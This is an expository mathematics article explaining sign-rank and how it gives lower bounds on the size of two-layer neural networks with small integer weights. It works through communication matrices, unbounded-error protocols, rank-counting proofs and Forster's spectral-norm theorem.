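# Sign-rank as a lower-bound tool for the expressive power of shallow neural networks

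## What is sign-rank, and how does a neural network become a matrix?

The sign-rank of a matrix of plus and minus signs is the lowest rank of any real matrix whose entries have those signs. It is a concept from linear algebra that is also used in communication complexity, circuit complexity and learning theory. For neural networks, researchers use it to prove impossibility results. Some functions are easy for a small network with two hidden layers, but a network with one hidden layer needs an enormous number of neurons to compute them, at least when its hidden weights are small integers. A proof of this kind is called a depth separation. Sign-rank gives a fairly clean one because it replaces a statement about every possible network with a statement about a single matrix.

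### Neurons, gates and two-layer networks

A neuron (circuit theorists call it a gate) takes numbers z₁, …, zₘ, multiplies each zᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the products and a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed function φ, called the activation, to the sum. Its output is φ(w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ + b).

A threshold gate (THR) outputs 1 when the weighted sum reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Its weights may have any size, though beyond a certain point larger ones add nothing. For a gate on m bits, integer weights of at most 2^O(m log m) always suffice, and some gates do need weights of that order, as *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) recalls. (O(…) means "at most a constant times", and Ω(…) means "at least a constant times".)

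A majority gate (MAJ), in the strict sense, outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. *Computing Majority by Constant Depth Majority Circuits with Low Fan-in Gates* (2016) treats it as the special case of a threshold gate in which every weight is 1. Circuit theorists also use the name for any threshold gate whose integer weights are at most polynomial in the number of inputs. The difference matters little, because a strict majority gate can simulate the looser kind. Five wires from the same input act as a weight of 5, wires from the negated input act as a negative weight, and constant inputs shift the threshold to the required value.

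The most common activation in the theory of modern networks is the ReLU, max(0, t), where t is the neuron's weighted sum. It turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU neuron outputs a real number rather than a bit.

A two-layer (or depth-two) network has one hidden layer of k neurons, each of which reads the whole input, and an output that takes the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden values. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, write that weighted sum as

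g(x, y) = u₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩ + ⟨v₁, y⟩ + b₁) + … + uₖσ(⟨wₖ, x⟩ + ⟨vₖ, y⟩ + bₖ).

Here σ is the activation, x and y are the two halves of the input, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The size of a network is its number of neurons, which is k here, or k + 1 if the output neuron is counted. The weight bound B is the largest absolute value allowed for any entry of the hidden-layer weights wᵢ and vᵢ. The margin is the smallest value of |g| over all inputs, provided g has the right sign on every input. Since there are finitely many inputs, a network whose output always has the right sign and is never 0 has a positive margin, though it may be very small.

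A network of threshold gates is written in shorthand with the top gate first. THR∘MAJ is a threshold gate applied to majority gates, and THR∘THR is a threshold gate applied to unrestricted threshold gates.

### The table of a function

Take a function f of 2n bits with values +1 ("yes") and −1 ("no"). Cut the input into two halves of n bits each, x and y, and draw a table with a row for every possible x and a column for every possible y. The entry in row x and column y is f(x, y). This is the communication matrix of f, a sign matrix with 2^n rows and 2^n columns. For n = 2, with x and y read as binary numbers, the function "is x greater than y?" has this table:

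| | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 00 | − | − | − | − |
| x = 01 | + | − | − | − |
| x = 10 | + | + | − | − |
| x = 11 | + | + | + | − |

For n = 100 the table has 2^200 entries, too many to write down, so it is used only in proofs. Whoever does the proof can choose how to cut the input bits. A different cut gives a different table, and a bound on network size that follows from any one of these tables is valid. Some authors use entries 0 and 1 instead of signs, but Lee and Shraibman note in *Lower Bounds in Communication Complexity* that the ranks of the two versions differ by at most one.

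The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. Equivalently, it is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it, where a rank-1 matrix has entries of the form a(x)·b(y), a number for the row times a number for the column. Two elementary facts do most of the work in what follows:

- Rank is subadditive: the rank of A + C is at most the rank of A plus the rank of C. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices and put the two sums together.
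- A matrix with only D distinct rows has rank at most D, however many rows it has in total, because repeated rows add nothing to the span.

A two-layer network gives a table just as f does, but with real entries. Let G be the matrix with entries g(x, y), and let Hᵢ be the matrix of the i-th hidden neuron's outputs on every input. Then G = u₁H₁ + … + uₖHₖ, so by subadditivity the rank of G is at most the sum of the ranks of the k neuron matrices. (An output bias would add a constant matrix, of rank 1.) The network computes f if and only if every entry of G has the same sign as the matching entry of the table of f. Since the size of the entries does not matter, the rank of the sign table is the wrong quantity to compare with the rank of G.

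### Sign-rank and its geometry

The rank of G should be compared with the sign-rank of F. The sign-rank of a sign matrix F is the smallest rank of any real matrix that has no zero entries and matches the signs of F entry by entry. F is such a matrix, so its sign-rank is at most its rank. If the network computes f, then G is also such a matrix, so the rank of G is at least the sign-rank of F.

A matrix has rank at most r exactly when each row x can be assigned a vector p(x) and each column y a vector q(y), both with r coordinates, so that the entry at (x, y) is the inner product ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩. So F has sign-rank at most r exactly when such vectors exist with ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩ positive wherever F has a plus and negative wherever it has a minus. Geometrically, each p(x) is a point in r-dimensional space, and each q(y) defines the half-space of points that have a positive inner product with it, bounded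 by a hyperplane through the origin. F has a plus where the row's point lies in the column's half-space and a minus where it lies on the other side of the hyperplane. The sign-rank is the smallest dimension in which such an arrangement exists. Half-spaces whose boundaries miss the origin can also be used if one dimension is added, as Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff explain in *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015).

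Learning theorists call sign-rank "dimension complexity". *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (Bun and Juvekar, 2026) describes it as the smallest number of real-valued features needed to write every function in a class as a linear classifier. In the table, x determines the features and y determines the classifier.

### Parity, greater-than and equality

The **parity** function f is +1 when its 2n input bits contain an even number of ones and −1 when they contain an odd number. Then f(x, y) = (−1)^(number of ones in x) · (−1)^(number of ones in y), where the first factor depends only on the row and the second only on the column. The sign matrix therefore has rank 1, so its sign-rank is also 1.

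The same calculation applies to any function of the form a(x)·b(y), where a and b are arbitrary ±1-valued functions of n bits, so every such function has sign-rank 1. There are 2^(2^n) choices for a, and a counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon shows that almost all of them need circuits of exponential size. Low sign-rank is therefore no evidence that a function is easy. Sign-rank can only give lower bounds on networks, and for parity the bound is useless. Yet *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* proves that a two-layer network of sigmoid neurons (activation 1/(1 + e^(−t))) needs at least on the order of m²/log² m connections to compute the parity of m bits, if its weights are polynomially bounded and its output must clear the decision threshold by a noticeable amount.

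**Greater-than.** The table above has the same signs as the matrix with entries 2(x − y) − 1, where x and y now stand for the numbers 0 to 3:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| x = 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| x = 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| x = 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Each entry is (2x − 1)·1 + 1·(−2y), a sum of two products, so the rank is at most 2. The same formula works for every n. The sign-rank is not 1, because every row of a sign-rank-1 table equals the first row or its negative, and the second row here is neither.

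The ordinary rank of the sign table is 2^n, the largest possible. Subtracting each row from the one below it leaves a single 2, in a different column each time, and these differences together with the all-minus top row span the whole space. For n = 100, the rank is about 10^30, while the sign-rank is 2.

**Equality.** Let f be +1 when x = y and −1 otherwise, so that the table has pluses on the diagonal and minuses everywhere else. Write i and j for the numbers that x and y encode. The expression (i − j)² − 1/2 equals −1/2 when i = j and is at least 1/2 when they differ, so its negative has the signs of the table. Multiplied out, that negative is

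(1/2 − i²)·1 + 2i·j + 1·(−j²),

three products, hence rank at most 3. The sign table itself is 2I − J, where I is the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 2 − 2^n, neither of them zero once n is at least 2, so again the ordinary rank is 2^n. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) uses these same two families, greater-than and equality up to a change of signs, to illustrate how far below the rank the sign-rank can lie.

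The formula for equality is easier to remember as a picture. For each i, the point (i, i²) lies on a parabola. The tangent at the j-th point passes exactly 1 below the neighbouring points, so raising it by 1/2 puts the j-th point below the line and leaves every other point above it. The points and lines are in the plane, but the lines do not pass through the origin, so the representation needs 2 + 1 = 3 dimensions.

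Alon and colleagues show that two dimensions are not enough for equality once the table has four rows. Four half-planes through the origin have four boundary lines, which cut the plane into eight wedges. Going around the origin crosses one line at a time, and each crossing flips one sign. The sign patterns of two wedges therefore differ in as many places as there are steps between them, counted the shorter way round. Any two rows of the four-by-four equality table differ in exactly two places, but no three of the eight wedges are pairwise two steps apart, so the four rows cannot all be represented. The sign-rank of equality is therefore exactly 3 for every n ≥ 2.

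Both upper bounds are cases of a general rule, which Alon and colleagues trace to earlier work by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. If the signs along each row change at most s times, the sign-rank is at most s + 1. This is because each row's signs match those of some polynomial of degree at most s, whose value at column j is the inner product of its s + 1 coefficients with the vector (1, j, j², …, j^s). Greater-than has one change per row and equality has at most two. The columns can be reordered first, which can lower the bound a great deal. In the parity table's natural order, the sign changes at every column, but if the even columns are placed before the odd ones, each row changes sign only once. The rule then gives a bound of 2, close to the true value of 1.

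Polynomials also explain many other small sign-ranks. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) observes that most natural geometric relations in a space of fixed dimension, such as whether a point lies on a line, have constant sign-rank, since the sign of one fixed polynomial in a few real coordinates decides them. Sign-rank can also grow with n and still count as small, because lower bounds for networks need tables whose sign-rank is exponential in n. For example, the expression x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ − 1/2 is positive exactly when x and y have a 1 in the same position. Its table of values has rank at most n + 1, and Alon and colleagues give n + 1 as the exact sign-rank.

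### Two parties who must beat a coin toss

Paturi and Simon (1986), in *Probabilistic Communication Complexity*, arrived at the same quantity through a game between two processors, whom later authors call Alice and Bob. Alice holds x, Bob holds y, and both know f. They send each other bits, which each may choose by tossing private coins with any bias, and at the end they output a guess at f(x, y). The protocol succeeds if, for every pair of inputs, the guess is right with probability strictly greater than 1/2. An advantage over a coin toss of one part in 2^n, or far less, is enough, so the model is called unbounded-error communication. The protocol's complexity is the number of bits sent in the worst case. Paturi and Simon wanted to know how powerful unrestricted random choice is when the input is split between two parties; they were not proposing a way to transmit anything reliably.

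They proved that if the table of f has sign-rank d, the shortest protocol uses either log₂ d bits, rounded up, or one bit more than that.

Paturi and Simon first show that one-way communication is enough, with at most one extra bit. Suppose Alice sends one of M possible messages, choosing message m with probability aₘ(x), and Bob then answers "yes" with probability bₘ(y). The chance of a "yes" is a₁(x)b₁(y) + … + a_M(x)b_M(y). Alice's probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from this chance leaves the sum of the products aₘ(x)·(bₘ(y) − 1/2). That sum is positive when f is +1 and negative when f is −1, and as a matrix it has rank at most M, so the sign-rank is at most M. For the converse, Paturi and Simon start from points and half-spaces in d dimensions and shift and rescale the coordinates into probabilities, which takes two additional messages.

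Greater-than shows how little such a protocol needs to achieve. Alice sends a single bit, which is 1 with probability x/2^n. Bob computes t = (y + 1/2)/2^n and answers "yes" with probability 1 − t/2 if he received a 1, and with probability (1 − t)/2 if he received a 0. The overall chance of "yes" works out to

1/2 + (x − y − 1/2)/2^(n+1),

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when x > y. The fraction is the rank-2 matrix from before, scaled down. In the worst case Alice and Bob beat the coin by 1/2^(n+2), and one bit has done the job. Equality takes two bits. Without randomness, Paturi and Simon note, both problems require n bits, which amounts to Alice sending her whole input.

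Lee and Shraibman present Mehlhorn and Schmidt's theorem that a deterministic protocol must communicate at least as many bits as the logarithm of the ordinary rank. For greater-than and equality, that logarithm is n. When Alice and Bob only need to be correct with probability greater than 1/2, sign-rank takes the place of ordinary rank.

The coins must be private because, if Alice and Bob could see the same random string, two bits would suffice for every function, as Alon and colleagues remark in a footnote. Alice would tell Bob whether the shared string equals x. If it does, Bob knows x and gives the correct answer, and otherwise he tosses a coin. This trick is not available with private coins. Paturi and Simon include a counting argument, due to Alon, Frankl and Rödl, that almost every function then needs about n/2 bits or more.

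### An upper bound, a lower bound and a division

A single threshold gate shows how sign-rank limits a network. The gate's weighted sum has the form a(x) + b(y), which as a matrix has rank at most 2. Subtracting the threshold preserves this form, since the constant can go into a(x), and a slight shift avoids exact zeros. So any function that one threshold gate computes has sign-rank at most 2, whatever the weights. Equality on two n-bit halves has sign-rank 3 when n ≥ 2, so no single threshold gate can compute it.

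A hidden layer changes the rank calculation because each hidden neuron applies its activation before the output neuron adds the results, and an activation can raise the rank enormously. For example, one threshold gate with weights ±1, ±2, ±4, …, ±2^(n−1) computes greater-than, and the table of its outputs has rank close to 2^n although the weighted sum inside it has rank 2. Small integer weights prevent such a large increase. Bun and Juvekar quote a 2001 result by Forster and colleagues that a two-layer circuit with k hidden threshold gates, whose integer weights have absolute value at most B, computes only functions of sign-rank O(nkB).

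The other half of the argument, usually the harder one, is a function whose table has large sign-rank, say at least R. One low-rank matrix with the right signs is enough to show that sign-rank is low, as in the examples above, but showing that it is high requires proving that none of the infinitely many real matrices with those signs has low rank. Alon and colleagues report that deciding whether a table has sign-rank at most 3 is already NP-hard, although an efficient algorithm exists for 2. After decades of study, Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski (2026) still call sign-rank "notoriously difficult to analyze" in *A Z_2-Topological Framework for Sign-rank Lower Bounds*. Even so, according to *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* (2017), every lower bound then known for the size of THR∘MAJ circuits started from sign-rank.

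If the table of f has sign-rank at least R, and a two-layer network with k hidden gates and weight bound B computes f, then R is at most a constant times nkB, so k is at least a constant times R/(nB). For example, if n = 100, B = 10 and R = 2^(n/2), the hidden layer needs at least 2^50/1000 gates, or about a trillion, up to a constant factor.

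## Why do small integer weights limit the rank of a two-layer network?

A short proof gives an upper bound on the sign-rank of a two-layer network, with an explicit constant in place of the O(…). Each hidden neuron's table has few distinct rows, so its rank is low, and the sum of k such tables still has fairly low rank.

### One neuron, one integer

Take a hidden neuron with activation φ, bias b, and integer weights w₁, …, wₙ on the bits of x and v₁, …, vₙ on the bits of y, where each bit is +1 or −1. Let s(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ and t(y) = ⟨v, y⟩. The neuron outputs φ(s(x) + t(y) + b), and H is the 2^n by 2^n table of these outputs.

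The row of H for x contains φ(s(x) + t(y) + b) for every y, so it depends on x only through s(x). Two inputs with the same value of s therefore have identical rows. So H has at most as many distinct rows as s has values, and its rank is at most that number.

The sum s(x) lies between −W and W, where W = |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ≤ Bn. Flipping the bit xᵢ changes s(x) by 2wᵢ, an even number, so the values of s are either all even or all odd. Thus s can take at most W + 1 values, namely −W, −W + 2, …, W. The table of a single neuron therefore has rank at most W + 1, and so at most Bn + 1.

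With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum is smallest when only the bits with negative weights are 1, and largest when only the bits with positive weights are 1. These extremes differ by W, so the sum can again take at most W + 1 integer values.

The rank-1 pieces can also be written down directly. Let [s(x) = r] stand for 1 if s(x) equals r and 0 otherwise. Then H(x, y) is the sum, over all values r of s, of

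[s(x) = r] · φ(r + t(y) + b),

and each term is a function of x times a function of y. Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, give the argument in this form for threshold gates. For each r they take the inputs x with s(x) = r and the inputs y for which the gate then outputs 1. These two sets mark out a rectangle of ones in the table. The rectangles do not overlap, and together they contain every 1. Uchizawa and Abe allow 2nw + 1 values for weights of absolute value up to w, which is about twice as many as necessary, and they call the result well known.

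A table with few distinct entries can still have high rank. The greater-than gate's table, for example, contains only zeros and ones, yet its rank is close to 2^n. For that gate, s takes a different value for every x, so we cannot discard any rows as repeats.

### A neuron with three bits on each side

Let n = 3, let all six weights be 1, and let the neuron be a threshold gate that outputs 1 when the sum of its six inputs is at least 0. Among the eight possible x, one has s(x) = −3, three have −1, three have 1 and one has 3. The table of outputs, with + and − for the input bits, is:

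| x | s(x) | −−− | −−+ | −+− | +−− | −++ | +−+ | ++− | +++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −−− | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −−+ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −+− | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +−− | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −++ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +−+ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ++− | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
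| +++ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has eight rows but only four distinct ones, so its rank is at most 4. The rank is exactly 4 because each new distinct row has a 1 in some column where all the earlier rows have a 0.

With the same weights, the rank depends on the activation φ but never exceeds 4. If φ leaves the sum unchanged, the entries are s(x) + t(y) and the rank is 2. If φ squares the sum, the entries are s(x)² + 2s(x)t(y) + t(y)², a sum of three products, and the rank is 3. For a ReLU neuron, the rank is 3 with bias 0 and 4 with bias 1.

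### Adding up the hidden layer

The table G of the network's real output is the sum of the k neuron tables Hᵢ, each multiplied by its output weight uᵢ, plus a constant matrix for the output bias c. Each neuron contributes rank at most Bn + 1 and the constant matrix at most 1, so

rank of G ≤ k(Bn + 1) + 1.

The same bound holds for the sign-rank of the function f that the network computes, provided the real output is never 0.

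A network whose real output is exactly 0 on some inputs needs a small change to its output bias c. Suppose the output neuron treats 0 as a plus. There are only finitely many inputs, so every negative output is at least some distance d > 0 below 0. Raising c by d/2 makes every zero output positive and changes no other sign. This change does not affect the bound, which already includes an output bias.

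For n = 20, B = 3 and k = 1000, each neuron's table has rank at most 61, and the sign-rank of the function is at most 61,001. The function's table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. That is not yet a dramatic gap, but it widens quickly as the input grows:

| n | Bound on the sign-rank (B = 3, k = 1000) | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61,001 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 121,001 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 301,001 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

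The left-hand figure grows in proportion to n, and the number of rows doubles with each additional bit.

For a lower bound on the number of neurons, solve the inequality for k. If f has sign-rank at least R, then

k ≥ (R − 1)/(Bn + 1).

In the earlier example, with n = 100, B = 10 and R = 2^50, this comes to about 1.12 trillion hidden neurons, with no unspecified constant.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove the bound in the form 4Bkn. They sort the rows of a neuron's table by ⟨w, x⟩ and its columns by ⟨v, y⟩, which does not affect the rank and turns the table into a grid of constant blocks. They then bound the rank by the range of the whole sum, x part and y part together. The range of the x part alone is enough, which saves a factor of about two, and the parity of s saves another. For n = 20, B = 3 and k = 1000, their bound is 240,000, roughly four times 61,001. This difference hardly matters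 when R is exponential in n.

### The theorem of 2001

Forster, Krause and colleagues proved this result for THR∘MAJ circuits in *Relations between communication complexity, linear arrangements, and computational complexity* (2001), before it was applied to modern neural networks. *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* restates the theorem as a bound of sn on the sign-rank of any function of two n-bit halves that has a THR∘MAJ circuit of size s. Uchizawa and Abe credit the counting argument to the 2001 paper and to a 1993 article by Hajnal and colleagues on threshold circuits of bounded depth.

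Setting B = 1 in the bound above gives k(n + 1) + 1, which for large circuits is slightly more than sn. The excess comes from counting one thing k times. Every column of Hᵢ is a function of x that depends only on sᵢ(x), the sum for neuron i. All functions of this kind form a vector space of dimension at most Wᵢ + 1, where Wᵢ is the total absolute weight that neuron i places on x. Each of these k spaces contains the constant functions, so they share at least one dimension, and it is enough to count that dimension once. Together they span at most

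1 + W₁ + … + Wₖ

dimensions. The columns of G all lie in this span, including the contribution of the output bias, which is constant. The sign-rank is therefore at most kBn + 1. For majority gates that read each input bit at most once, B is 1, and a circuit with k hidden gates and one output gate has size s = k + 1. Then kn + 1 is at most sn, as in the theorem.

The sum W₁ + … + Wₖ is the total absolute weight on the connections from x to the hidden layer. A network that computes a function of sign-rank R must have a total of at least R − 1, however it divides the weight among its neurons. If we replace each integer weight with parallel unit-weight wires, so that a weight of 5 becomes five wires, the network needs at least R − 1 wires from x to the hidden layer.

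In this form the bound is sometimes exact. One example is the function that is +1 when x and y, with inputs of 0 and 1, both have a 1 in the same position. A network can compute it with n hidden neurons, where the i-th computes the AND of xᵢ and yᵢ and the output neuron checks whether their sum exceeds 1/2. Each hidden neuron puts weight 1 on a single bit of x, so the total weight is n and the bound is n + 1, which is the exact sign-rank that Alon and colleagues give for this function. The cruder formula k(Bn + 1) + 1 gives n² + n + 1 for the same network, because it includes n connections from x to every neuron when each has only one.

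*The Sign-Rank of AC0* (Razborov and Sherstov, 2008) applies the 2001 theorem and states the bound in terms of the weights. The circuits have arbitrary weights at the top gate and integer weights of absolute value at most w at the bottom gates. For a particular function with a parameter m, the size must be at least 2^Ω(m)/w, so doubling w halves the number of neurons that the bound requires. The required size remains exponential in m even if w also grows exponentially, provided the constant in w's exponent is small enough.

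### The same count from a protocol

Alice and Bob can turn a two-layer network into an unbounded-error protocol, and the number of messages is again k(Bn + 1) + 1. *Weights at the Bottom* sketches the idea, which is to choose one bottom gate at random, with probability proportional to the size of its weight at the top, and evaluate only that gate.

First rescale each neuron so that its outputs hᵢ(x, y) lie between −1 and 1, and adjust uᵢ to compensate. Let S = |u₁| + … + |uₖ| + |c|. Alice picks neuron i with probability |uᵢ|/S, or the output bias with probability |c|/S. If she picked a neuron, she sends Bob its index i together with the integer sᵢ(x). Bob knows y and the network, so he can work out hᵢ(x, y) exactly. He answers "yes" with probability (1 + hᵢ)/2 if uᵢ is positive and (1 − hᵢ)/2 if it is negative. If Alice picked the output bias, Bob answers "yes" when c is positive and "no"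 when it is negative. Averaged over Alice's choice, the probability of "yes" is

1/2 + g(x, y)/(2S),

where g is the network's real output. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when g is positive.

Alice can send at most Bn + 1 different messages for each neuron, plus one for the output bias. Paturi and Simon's argument shows that a one-way protocol with M possible messages implies a sign-rank of at most M, which gives a second proof of the bound. For n = 20, B = 3 and k = 1000, there are at most 61,001 messages, so Alice can send any of them in 16 bits, whereas sending all of x would take 20.

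The advantage over a coin toss is |g(x, y)|/(2S), which can be tiny if the top weights differ greatly in size. Any error in Bob's evaluation of the chosen gate would have to be even smaller. If the weights on x are small integers, Alice can send sᵢ(x) exactly using few bits, so Bob makes no error. With very large weights, the sum can take as many bits to send as x itself, in which case the protocol saves no communication.

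### What can vary freely

The proof works for any activation function, including a threshold, a ReLU, a sigmoid, a sine wave or an arbitrary lookup table, and each neuron can have a different one. The bound therefore also covers symmetric gates, such as parity gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. Such a gate is a neuron with all weights equal to 1 and an activation that maps the count to the desired output. Razborov and Sherstov point out that their lower bound carries over to a threshold gate on top of arbitrary symmetric gates, again using the 2001 paper.

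The output weights can be real numbers of any size, since scaling Hᵢ does not increase its rank. The proof also needs no margin, because it uses only the sign of each entry of G, and 10^−100 has the same sign as 1. The bound therefore applies to THR∘MAJ, where the top gate has unrestricted weights.

The argument counts distinct rows, so it needs only the weights on x to be small integers. The weights on y and the hidden bias can be any real numbers, although Malach and Shalev-Shwartz assume that they too are integers between −B and B. Counting columns instead restricts only the weights on y. The choice can differ from neuron to neuron, because subadditivity needs only a bound on the rank of each Hᵢ. The bound k(Bn + 1) + 1 can therefore fail only if at least one neuron has large or fractional weights on both x and y.

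The same reasoning extends to hidden units more complicated than a neuron. If a unit depends on x through z different integer sums, each with at most Bn + 1 values, then its table has at most (Bn + 1)^z distinct rows. Uchizawa and Abe prove a bound of this form for the AND of z threshold gates. A unit that outputs the larger of two weighted sums has z = 2, so its table has rank at most (Bn + 1)². For a fixed z, the bound is polynomial in n and B, so a similar limit, with a larger exponent, applies to a hidden layer of such units.

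### Integer weights and a fixed split

An upper limit on the weights does little to restrict a gate unless the weights are integers. For example, the greater-than gate has weights of up to 2^(n−1). Dividing its weights and threshold by 2^n makes every weight at most 1/2 in absolute value, but the gate still computes the same function and s still takes 2^n different values.

The size of the weights relative to the spacing of their grid limits the number of distinct sums. If all the weights on x are multiples of 1/N and at most B in absolute value, multiplying them by N gives integers of absolute value at most NB, and changing the activation undoes the scaling. The neuron's table therefore has rank at most NBn + 1. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz handle real weights by rounding them to such a grid. This step does need a margin, so that the rounding cannot change a sign.

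Large integer weights do not allow a higher rank if they produce few distinct sums. If all n weights on x equal one million, s takes only n + 1 values, just as it would if they all equalled 1. The bound in terms of B covers the worst case, where the weights differ enough for the sums to spread over the whole range.

The proof also requires every neuron's table to split the input into x and y in the same way, because adding H₁ to H₂ makes sense only if the entry in a given row and column belongs to the same input in both. The lower bound on the sign-rank of f must use the same split.

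Whether the method gives a useful bound can depend on how the prover splits the input variables between rows and columns. Inner product mod 2 is the parity of the number of positions i where xᵢ and yᵢ are both 1. If n is even and the first n/2 pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) go to the rows and the rest to the columns, the function in ±1 form is the product of a factor that depends only on the row and a factor that depends only on the column. Its sign-rank is then 1, and the bound on k is trivial. If x labels the rows and y the columns instead, every pair is split. Jürgen Forster proved that the sign-rank is then exponential in n, and *Weights at the Bottom* attributes to this result the 2^Ω(n) lower bound on the size of any THR∘MAJ circuit for the function.

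## How is a matrix shown to have high sign-rank?

The bound k ≥ (R − 1)/(Bn + 1) is useful only when R, the proven lower bound on the table's sign-rank, is large. Few arguments give a large R, and Bun and Juvekar survey them all in about a paragraph. The table has N = 2^n rows and N columns. For explicit tables, only the method Jürgen Forster introduced has produced values of R that grow like a power of N.

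### Most tables have high sign-rank

Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl showed in 1985 that most N by N sign matrices have sign-rank proportional to N. They compared the number of all N by N sign matrices, 2^(N²), with the number that have sign-rank at most r. A matrix of sign-rank at most r is determined by 2N vectors with r coordinates each, or 2Nr real numbers. Each entry is the sign of an inner product of two of these vectors, which is a polynomial of degree 2 in those numbers. The number of matrices with sign-rank at most r is therefore at most the number of sign patterns that N² polynomials of degree 2 in 2Nr variables can produce.

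Hugh Warren bounded that number in 1968. If t polynomials of degree at most D depend on m variables, and t ≥ m, they produce at most (cDt/m)^m sign patterns, where c is a constant. Here the bound is

(cN/r)^(2Nr).

For patterns without zeros, c = 4e ≈ 10.9 is large enough. With r = N/16, the bound is about 2^(0.93N²), a tiny fraction of the 2^(N²) possible N × N sign matrices. For N = 64, fewer than one sign matrix in 2^285 has sign-rank 4 or less.

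Counting sign changes gives an upper bound. A matrix whose rows each change sign at most s times has sign-rank at most s + 1. A random row of N signs changes sign about N/2 times, so a typical matrix has sign-rank at most slightly above N/2. Random matrices thus typically have sign-rank between N/16 and roughly N/2.

This does not help with depth separations. A separation needs a function that a small three-layer network can compute, and only 2^poly(n) functions have such a network if the network's weights take polynomially many bits to write down. These functions are a vanishing fraction of all 2^(N²) tables, so all of them could be among the exceptions.

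### Forster's theorem

Forster's theorem (2002) gives a lower bound that one can calculate for a particular matrix. It uses the spectral norm ‖F‖, the largest factor by which F can stretch a vector. Equivalently, ‖F‖ is the largest value of uᵀFv over all vectors u and v of length 1. For an N by N sign matrix, the norm is at least √N, because F maps each coordinate vector to a column of length √N. It is at most N, which the all-plus matrix attains. The theorem is

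sign-rank of F ≥ N/‖F‖.

Hardt and Vijayaraghavan's *Lecture 6* presents the proof roughly as follows. Suppose F has sign-rank r. Then there are vectors p(x) and q(y) with r coordinates such that ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩ has the sign F(x, y). The proof rescales all these vectors to length 1, which doesn't change any signs. Let T be the sum of |⟨p(x), q(y)⟩| over all N² entries. The proof bounds T from above and below.

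**The upper bound.** Since F(x, y) is the sign of ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩, T is also the sum of F(x, y)⟨p(x), q(y)⟩ over all x and y. Let Pᵢ be the vector of the i-th coordinates of all the p(x), and Qᵢ the same for the q(y). The i-th coordinate contributes PᵢᵀFQᵢ to the sum, which is at most ‖F‖ · |Pᵢ| · |Qᵢ|. The squared lengths |Pᵢ|² add up to N because there are N unit vectors p(x), and the |Qᵢ|² add up to N for the same reason. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the products |Pᵢ||Qᵢ| then add up to at most N, so T ≤ N‖F‖.

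**The lower bound.** Each inner product lies between −1 and 1, so its absolute value is at least its square, and T is at least the sum of ⟨p(x), q(y)⟩² over all entries. Fix one column vector q and add up ⟨p(x), q⟩² over all x. The sums along r perpendicular directions total N. If the points p(x) are balanced, meaning that the sum is the same for every unit vector q, its value must be N/r. The N columns together then give T ≥ N²/r. Comparing the two bounds,

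N²/r ≤ T ≤ N‖F‖, hence r ≥ N/‖F‖.

The points p(x) that come with a low-rank matrix may be unbalanced. For example, they may all lie close to one axis, in which case a vector q perpendicular to that axis has tiny inner products with all of them. The key step in Forster's proof shows that some linear map A always corrects this. The proof replaces p(x) with Ap(x) and q(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀq(y). This leaves the inner products unchanged, and rescaling the new vectors to length 1 preserves the signs.

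The points (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), for example, are nearly parallel. When they are scaled to unit length, their squared inner products with the horizontal unit vector add up to about 1.98, but those with the vertical one add up to only 0.02. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns the points into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and both sums become 1 after the new points are scaled to unit length.

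To see why a suitable A exists, first nudge the points so that any r of them are linearly independent. A small enough nudge changes no sign. If N = r the theorem holds trivially, so assume N > r and look for the invertible A that minimises

Σₓ ln |Ap(x)| − (N/r) ln |det A|.

Multiplying A by a constant does not change this expression. If A shrinks a j-dimensional subspace by a large factor e^L, it shortens at most j of the points by that much, because at most j of them lie in the subspace. The first term then falls by at most about jL, while the second rises by the larger amount (N/r)jL. The expression therefore grows as A becomes very lopsided, so it has a minimum. At the minimum, changing A to (I + εE)A has no first-order effect in ε for any symmetric E, which is equivalent to the rescaled points being balanced.

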